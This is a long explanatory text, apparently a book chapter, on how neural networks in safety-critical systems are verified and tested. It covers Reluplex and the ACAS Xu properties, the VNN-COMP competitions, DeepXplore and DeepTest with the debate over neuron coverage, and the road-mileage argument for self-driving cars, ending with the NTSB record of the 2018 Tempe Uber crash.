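The solver also tightens the limits on each variable as it goes. If it finds that a ReLU's input must be positive, it can treat that ReLU as linear from then on. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

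To compare Reluplex with existing solvers, the group gave five of them eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. All eight questions had solutions. Two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it. But a fast method that worked for every ReLU network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

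One of these problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause joins three terms with "or", such as "A or B or not C". A ReLU network can represent any such list. Let true be 1 and false be 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three terms are 0, the result is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. The network adds the results for n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies them all. A program that could quickly decide whether the network can output n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

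The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. The expression Katz and colleagues give to enforce this allows other values, such as 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the property can require this expression to be zero.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a network trained for a practical task may be much easier to verify. On ACAS Xu, Reluplex averaged at most 69 nested splits for each property, although each network has 300 ReLUs.

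### Ten properties

The group wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied. The times are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
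| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
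| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The work took about ten days of computing time in total. For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits, an average of about 37,000 for each network it settled.

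The violation of property 8 was a real fault. For one input, the network's output differed from that of the table it was supposed to replace, and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. The developers planned to retrain the network, but retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would no longer apply and would have to be run again.

The group treated the 35 violations of property 2 differently. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The proof attempt had therefore exposed a mistake in the specification. The Liverpool group similarly had to rewrite its head-on rule after giving its agent better judgement.

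Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory, as happens with adversarial examples. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and allowed every input value to vary by up to a set amount. For two of the five, a change of 0.05 on the network's scale was enough to alter the advisory, but no change of 0.025 or less could do so. Checking larger changes took much longer, with one proof going from 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 to four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

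### How much of the network a property covers

A proof covers every input in its region, but the region may be small. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft flying fast. These conditions cover about one forty-millionth of the network's input space. Volume is a crude measure of coverage, since this region is more dangerous than most of the rest. Even so, the proof does not establish how the network behaves outside the region, for example when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

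Property 7 covered the entire input range of its network, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. Engineers might want to prove that every network matches the table everywhere, but the table has entries only at separate points, so someone would have to decide what counts as correct between those points.

The properties also concern the advisory and not the collision. In property 3, our aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they close the gap at 1,940 feet per second or faster. Even from 1,800 feet, they meet in less than a second. If the aircraft starts a strong turn immediately, the sideways distance it covers in that time is

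½ × speed × turn rate × time² = ½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

where 0.052 is 3 degrees per second in radians. The proof guarantees that the network will not output "clear of conflict", but by then none of its other advisories would make much difference. To miss the intruder by 500 feet, the aircraft would have to begin the turn about 4.4 seconds before the meeting, when the intruder was still some 8,600 feet away. Property 3 says nothing about the advisory at that distance.

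The Liverpool work had the same gap, where the agent obeyed its verified rule but still flew into another aircraft because the sensor had failed. Here the aircraft may collide even if the sensors work perfectly and the network satisfies its property, because the property applies too late to prevent it.

### Following the whole encounter

To prove that the aircraft avoid each other, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next inputs. They start with a set of possible positions and calculate every advisory the network might issue for them. From these they calculate every position the aircraft could reach a moment later, and repeat until the aircraft have passed each other. If none of the sets contains a collision, the aircraft cannot collide under the stated assumptions about how they fly.

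The method can almost never compute the sets exactly, so to be safe it must overestimate them, and the overestimates accumulate. If each step makes the set 10% too large, after 40 steps it is about 45 times its true size and may include collisions that could never occur. Engineers can reduce the error by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, but they must then track more pieces.

Katz and colleagues left this analysis for future work. They suggested combining their proofs with another group's search for regions where a table-based ACAS X controller could not cause a collision. A closed-loop proof would have to cover the pilot or autopilot's delay in following the advisory and the intruder's own turns, which the ten properties leave out.

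One early closed-loop method, *Verisig* (2018), handles controllers that use sigmoids. It relies on the fact that the sigmoid satisfies a simple differential equation:

dσ/dx = σ(1 − σ)

A vehicle's equations of motion are also differential equations, so Verisig can convert the network into the same form and give both to an existing tool for analysing motion. This doesn't work directly for ReLUs, which have no such equation. The paper proposes approximating other kinds of network with sigmoids, with a known limit on the error.

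Another approach is to prove stability with a Lyapunov function, as the F-15 engineers had tried. This is easier for a fixed network because the controller cannot change during the proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 80 such problems about a controller for a small four-rotor aircraft. Two tools settled every one, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12. But the designers of the problems had replaced the aircraft's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the tools would only have to handle ReLUs. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and someone must separately show how closely it matches the aircraft.

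### When rounding affects the proof

The mathematics behind Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but computers normally round numbers. Katz and colleagues chose rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. The group acknowledged that these checks and rebuilds increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

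A rounding error can produce a false violation or a false proof. An engineer can easily catch a false violation by running the network on the reported input, but a false proof is more dangerous because it gives the engineer no input to test.

Rounding might explain a small disagreement over property 2. Katz and colleagues reported that 35 of the 36 networks violated it. The 2026 competition used the same properties, and its results appear to list the networks in order. If so, 34 of those 36 networks violated the property, and at least five tools proved that each of the other two satisfied it. One of the 2017 violations may therefore have been false, though a slight difference in how the two groups set up the problem could also explain the disagreement.

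Even a correct proof about exact numbers may not apply to the network on board, because the flight computer also rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get different answers from the same weights. The difference is usually tiny, but it can change which advisory the network selects when two have nearly equal scores.

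The competition's organisers had to deal with this in their rules. To allow for rounding, they used to accept a violation slightly outside the stated limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another found a violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within its limits. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. The rule makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline case may still come out differently on another system.

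An engineer can avoid much of this trouble by proving a stronger property than necessary. For example, if the score for "clear of conflict" must exceed another score, the engineer can require a margin larger than the maximum possible rounding error. Finding that maximum requires analyzing the flight computer's arithmetic. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, accounts for its own rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

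### The 2026 competition

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. All the tools run on rented computers of equal cost. Entrants must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test cases (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It had won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). Vibecheck came second, settling 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

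ACAS Xu is still one of the test problems, and its 186 cases now include properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Three tools settled every case within a limit of under two minutes each, including the five that Reluplex had left open. They proved 139 and found violations in 47. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours per network on property 1. PyRAT took between one and three seconds on what appear to be the same cases, although it ran on more powerful hardware.

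Much of the improvement comes from better limits. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a highest and a lowest value and loses track of how the neurons depend on each other. The leading tools instead enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

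The x cancels, so the tool proves the true limit without splitting. In a large network, the lines leave some slack at each layer, and the tools must still split when the total is too great. They calculate the limits for many cases at once on graphics processors.

The networks in the competition are now up to ten thousand times the size of those in ACAS Xu:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Cases settled by the winner |
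|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising objects in small images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, recognising objects in photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify its properties. The VGG-16 cases all test whether small changes to a particular photograph can alter the answer, and some change only one pixel, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a range of distances, angles and speeds. On another set of image networks, trained specifically to resist small changes, the winner settled only 38 of 60 cases, though the designer had deliberately included many hard ones. None of the image results proves that a network recognises objects correctly in photographs nobody has checked, because no one can express what a car looks like as a list of linear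 constraints.

The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The organisers can test for false proofs only when they know the answer in advance. For one set of problems, they built networks from 3-SAT formulas, as in the NP-completeness proof, and knew which formulas had a solution. Four tools answered all 100 problems correctly, while a deliberately simple one got 14 wrong.

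Usually nobody knows the correct answer, and the organisers then accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a violation. ACT, which came tenth overall, received full marks for claiming to have proved all 200 cases in a set of image networks where the winner proved 123. That may be a real advance, but the designers of the set had removed the cases with easily found violations, and they warn that the set may not reveal faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

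## Searching for errors in networks that steer cars: DeepXplore and DeepTest

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, so engineers can write a property about the intruder's distance and direction and try to prove it. A network that steers a car takes a camera image, which at 640 by 480 pixels in three colours contains 921,600 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. In 2017 two groups of researchers, both including Kexin Pei and Suman Jana of Columbia University, built tools that search such networks for errors instead of trying to prove that there are none.

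### The missing answer

A tester normally compares a program's output with the correct one, which for steering usually comes from a human driver. Udacity, an online education company, published road images with the steering angle the driver was using in each. There are no recorded angles for the same roads in fog or at dusk, and recording a drive in every kind of weather would be very expensive. The driver's angle is also not the only acceptable one, because a car can stay safely in its lane at slightly different angles.

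Developers therefore relied mostly on the average error over recorded images they had held back from training. In 2013 researchers found a reason to distrust that average.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. For an image x, they tried to

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

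where r is the change, f(x + r) is the network's answer for the changed image, and l is a wrong answer of the researchers' choice. The result is called an adversarial example. They managed to produce one for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

One of these networks recognised every handwritten digit in its training set and misread 1.54% of new ones. When the researchers changed the training images by an average of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy on them fell to zero, although a person could still read the digits. Random noise did much less damage. Even when the noise was about 15 times as strong and people could hardly read the digits, a network still got 51% of them right.

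Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up the 784 pixels of a digit image, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 784 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 3.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only 0.14. A test on ordinary images is therefore very unlikely to include an adversarial example, and the average error stays low however many exist.

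Such a precise pattern is just as unlikely to appear on a road by chance. The 2017 tools looked for errors under changes that a car might meet, such as different light or bad weather.

### DeepXplore: several networks, one image

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, dealt with the missing answer by running several networks on the same image. If two of them steer left and the third steers right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody needs to know the correct angle to notice. The tool creates such images in four steps:

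1. It takes an image on which all the networks agree. Call their answer c.
2. It picks one network, j, at random and calculates how a change to each pixel would affect every network's confidence in c.
3. It changes the image a little at a time to increase the total below.
4. It stops when network j gives a different answer from the others.

The total is

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in c, and the sum runs over all the networks except j. The last term is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Suppose three networks are each 90% confident in c, and λ₁ = 1. Without the last term, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to x lowers network j's confidence to 0.3 but the other two networks' only to 0.85 and 0.8, the total rises to 0.85 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.35.

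Pei and colleagues limited DeepXplore to image changes that could occur with a real camera. The tool could brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black spots that imitate dirt on the lens.

DeepXplore tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising digits, recognising objects in photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 images and changing only the brightness, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three steering networks. In one example, a network correctly steered left, but steered right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. All three steering networks had scored above 99.9% on recorded images, though this score was one minus the mean squared error, not the percentage of correct answers.

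The method cannot find an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues did not consider this a significant problem, because developers usually build their networks independently. But their own steering networks were all versions of one Nvidia design and were trained on the same Udacity images. Szegedy and colleagues had also found that many adversarial examples for one network fool others, including networks trained on entirely different images. Rushby's self-checking pair depended on a similar assumption, that two faulty computers would give different outputs.

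The group also added 100 of the new images to the 60,000 training images for three digit-recognition networks, labelling each new image with the answer that most of the networks gave. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding the same number of ordinary or adversarial images. The group did not report this experiment for the steering networks, where a majority of similar networks might well agree on a wrong angle.

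### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore's last term comes from a measure that Pei and colleagues introduced to show how much of a network a set of tests has exercised. Structural coverage of the code could not show this, since ten random inputs ran every line of each program. Neuron coverage instead counts neurons:

coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test input x) / (total number of neurons)

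Here out(n, x) is the neuron's output for the input x, and t is a threshold the tester chooses. The paper's formula requires the output to exceed the threshold for every input, but its description of the experiments requires this for only one input.

Take a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for image 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
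| Output for image 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.5 at least once | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Image 1 alone covers A and D, or 50%. Adding image 2 covers B and raises the total to 75%. A tester who wanted full coverage would next look for an image that activates C. With a threshold of 0.75, the same two images cover only A and B, so a coverage figure means little unless the threshold is also given.

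Pei and colleagues supported the measure by showing, in a digit-recognition network of 268 neurons, that the set of active neurons depends on what is in the image. Two images of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and had 74 of them in common, while two images of different digits had only 46 in common.

DeepXplore's evidence that coverage improves testing is weaker. In three trials on images of handwritten digits, including coverage in the search produced about a tenth fewer disagreements between networks but more diverse images. DeepXplore measured diversity by how much the pixel values had changed from the original image, so a higher figure may only mean that the image was more distorted.

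### DeepTest: one network, different weather

DeepXplore needs at least two networks, but *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one because it compares that network's outputs for two versions of the same scene. Adding fog to a photograph does not move the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It lets them check a program without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who cannot calculate the sine of 20° can still check that a calculator gives the same value for the sine of 160°.

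The tool makes nine kinds of change to an image: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, fog and rain. The researchers created the fog and rain with Photoshop filters. Since they had the driver's angle for each original image, they used it in the rule:

(driver's angle − network's angle for the changed image)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. With λ = 1, the tool reported 9,018 errors in fog and 6,133 in rain. With λ = 10, it reported 2,801 in fog and 63 in rain. Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, and their total of 6,339 errors depends heavily on that choice.

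They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. The largest steering angle in the data was 25 degrees, which the researchers rescaled to 1. From the errors they list, one can work out how far each network could differ from the driver before the tool reported an error:

| Network | MSE | Allowed difference | Errors in fog | Errors in rain | Other errors | Total |
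|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 4,112 | 27 | 715 | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 14° | 201 | 650 | 241 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 18° | 135 | 64 | 194 | 393 |

Epoch was the least accurate network on ordinary images but had the fewest reported errors, at least partly because the rule allowed it the largest difference. The table is therefore a poor way to rank the networks. It is more useful for finding particular weaknesses, such as Rambo's in fog, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the reported errors. The errors on those 4,112 images probably come from a few faults.

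The researchers checked the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. Simple changes such as rotation can cause false alarms because a road that appears at a steep angle may really need different steering. To limit these, the researchers had counted errors only for changes that left the network's average error close to its original value. But this filter also excludes any change that makes the network fail on most images, and a tester would particularly want to know about such a change.

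DeepTest also searched for combinations of changes that would raise neuron coverage. Starting from 100 images, it raised coverage from 25% to 51% in Epoch and from 46% to 88% in one part of Chauffeur. This search produced 820 of the errors, while fog and rain alone, without guidance from coverage, produced 5,189.

The researchers retrained Epoch with about two-thirds of the fog and rain images added to its training data, then tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it also improved slightly on the original images. However, the training and test images came from the same recording, and the same filters had created the weather in both. The experiment shows that a network can learn to cope with fog added in Photoshop on a road it has seen, but this may not help it much in real fog.

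Both tools also test one image at a time. A wrong steering angle in one frame may do no harm if the network corrects it in the next, but a series of small errors that the rule allows might take the car off the road. Neither study involved driving a car or simulating a whole journey.

### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Other researchers soon questioned neuron coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that accompanied it. Another paper that year reported the finding stated in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

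Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these early studies, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples by adding a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which steered cars. They then correlated coverage with three qualities of each set: how often the images fooled the network, how natural they looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible answers.

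Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and errors found. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and both came from the same digit network. Thirty-three were negative. For naturalness, one of the 64 results was strongly favourable to coverage and 44 were unfavourable.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate a good set of tests. Their figures on errors found support a milder conclusion, that coverage and errors found were almost unrelated. At every threshold above zero, the average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.09. Their evidence on naturalness is more damaging. When they ran the published code of DeepXplore and DeepTest, many of the road scenes turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. No driver could steer correctly from a white image, so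 a network's failure on one is not a meaningful error.

They also found that searching for higher neuron coverage can favour one answer. In a digit-recognition network, images of an 8 tended to activate the most neurons. After the researchers raised the coverage of a balanced set of digit images by about 40%, the network classified 45% of the images as 8s.

They also argue, with a hypothetical example, that full neuron coverage can leave combinations of neurons untested. Suppose one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. One image containing both gives full coverage, so the tester never has to try a stop sign on an empty road. Two neurons have four combinations of active and inactive, and n neurons have 2ⁿ. MC/DC partly fixed a similar weakness in coverage testing of aircraft software.

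It is also doubtful that a single neuron is the right thing to count. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated one neuron had features in common, such as a particular pen stroke, but the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons had just as much in common. An inactive neuron also doesn't help the tester work out what the tests missed, as an unexecuted line of code would, because nobody knows what the neuron is for.

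### The reply to the critics

Harel-Canada and colleagues "do not claim that NC [neuron coverage] is useless", and they note that researchers have raised similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary software. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, go further and reject the standard that most of these studies used to judge coverage. They argue that coverage was never meant to measure how many errors a set of tests finds. A hundred adversarial images of a motorway might all fool a network, but if none of them shows a junction, the set should have low coverage even though it finds many errors.

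This is a good answer to the correlations with adversarial success, but it does not show that high neuron coverage is useful. Kim and colleagues accept that a coverage measure must help testers find faults. They recommend judging it by real faults or, since no comprehensive collection of those exists, by artificial ones. In mutation testing, researchers deliberately make mistakes in a network's code or training, such as a badly chosen setting, and count how many of the faulty versions the tests detect. Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of an image network. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them, and the same images, altered slightly without changing the original network's answers, detected 46.

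Other researchers tried to improve the measure. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focused on the parts of a network that most affect its output. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool that reports six kinds of coverage, including a version of MC/DC, so that developers can see what their tests have exercised.

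NLC, a 2023 redesign, dropped the threshold and measured how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues show that coverage can then fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. NLC already avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest result was up to 10% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

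### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys many measures derived from it, which count groups of neurons or paths through several layers. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) still describes such structural measures as the predominant type and examines them on language models. But researchers now use them alongside other kinds of measures, and *ADEPT* (2026), a tool that runs the main measures through one interface, includes four of these alternatives.

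Surprise adequacy compares the neurons' outputs for a test image with their outputs for the training images. It resembles the novelty detector for the F-15, except that here the tester wants some novel data. Researchers turn it into a coverage measure by dividing the range of surprise into intervals and counting how many intervals the tests reach. Two members of Kim's group helped devise this measure, so they have some stake in the debate.

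Input distribution coverage uses a separate network to reduce each test image to a few numerical features, then counts which combinations of feature values the tests include. It ignores the neurons of the network under test. For example, three features divided into four ranges each give 48 possible pairs of ranges from different features, so tests that include 36 of them have 75% coverage. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. It can also show that the tests lack, say, dark images of bends, if the features happen to correspond to something a person can recognise. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for using measures of this sort together with structural ones, partly because structural measures can be burdensome when developers keep retraining the network.

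Deep boundary coverage measures how well the tests explore the borders between answers, where a small change in the image matters most. The mutation score, which Kim and colleagues used in their experiment with faulty networks, comes closest to measuring what a tester wants to know, but it depends on the artificial mistakes resembling those that developers make.

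## Showing safety by driving: the mileage argument and the 2018 Tempe crash

Developers of self-driving cars relied much more on road tests than on image tests such as DeepXplore and DeepTest. In a road test, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and the company counts miles and crashes. Road tests include what image tests leave out, such as the brakes and the behaviour of other drivers. But deaths are so rare per mile that a company must drive an enormous number of miles to show that its car is as safe as a human driver.

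### 275 million miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a developer must drive far enough that a car with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 US road death rate as its benchmark. That year 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, less than 0.5% of the distance required.

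The benchmark counts deaths, not fatal crashes. One crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are somewhat rarer, and showing that a vehicle matches their rate would take somewhat more driving.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, with only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

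Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more ambitious claims, and for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
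| Better than human drivers, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving the distance in the last row would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the car were only 5% better, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

### The same limit in flight software

Aviation engineers had already met this problem, which Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show that a catastrophic failure occurs no more than once in a billion hours, the same formula requires three billion hours of testing without one, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. Running several separately written programs side by side did not solve the problem, because engineers would still have to show that the programs would not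 fail together.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked what a record without failures allows someone to predict. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees x hours without a failure. The chance of another x hours without one is

∫e^(−2rx)dr / ∫e^(−rx)dr = (1/2x)/(1/x) = 1/2

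Past success therefore supports only an even bet on the same amount of future success, unless the assessor has other reasons for confidence.

Developers normally have reasons besides mileage to think a car is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list by a co-author of a follow-up to the RAND report, points out that nobody would develop a car without many precautions. The follow-up therefore calculated how much the miles add to the confidence a developer already has. This is more realistic than assuming no initial confidence, but strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how confident the developer was to begin with.

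### When earlier miles stop counting

The formula assumes that r stays the same during and after the test, but a software update can change it. If the hundred-car fleet received an update every month, it would drive only about 1.8 million miles with each version. The developer may argue that an update was too small to matter, but has to support that argument by analyzing the change, because the fleet drove the earlier miles with a different program. The managers of NASA's Remote Agent refused an in-flight patch for much the same reason.

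Moving to a new city can also change r, even if the software stays the same. An engineer had worked out how quickly a fleet could match the human crash rate. In reply, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that the miles must come from "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the miles driven by humans.

Rare conditions can account for most of a car's death rate. Suppose the rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles on ordinary roads but 100 on icy ones, and 1% of driving is on ice. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.5, which is worse than the human average. A test in a warm city would measure only the rate of 0.5 on ordinary roads.

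### Evidence that does not depend on miles

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road testing with simulation, scenario testing and small pilot schemes, though they expected some uncertainty to remain until the cars were in public use. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner made more specific proposals in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016).

One was fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a sensor reading or delay a message and check that the car stays safe. They can do this thousands of times in simulation instead of waiting for the fault to occur on a road. NASA had similarly inserted a wrong command every half second into the F-15's simulated manoeuvres. Fault injection covers only the kinds of fault that testers think of.

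Koopman and Wagner also proposed staged deployment. A company might begin on a few roads in good weather and relax the restrictions as evidence builds up. This reduces the situations the car must handle at first, provided something keeps it within the restrictions.

Finally, they suggested a simple runtime monitor, as in the F-15's floating limiter and the Simplex architecture, so that engineers could concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor. A car on a busy road is harder to protect this way because something must still bring it to a stop in a sensible place after its software is switched off.

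None of these methods gives a death rate, but they provide reasons to expect a low one, which the developer can combine with the miles driven. Uber's test programme in Arizona already had fixed routes and a speed limit, but it relied on a person as the monitor.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving system, which combined cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

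The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of what the system detected:

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
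| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the crash but had trouble predicting her movement.

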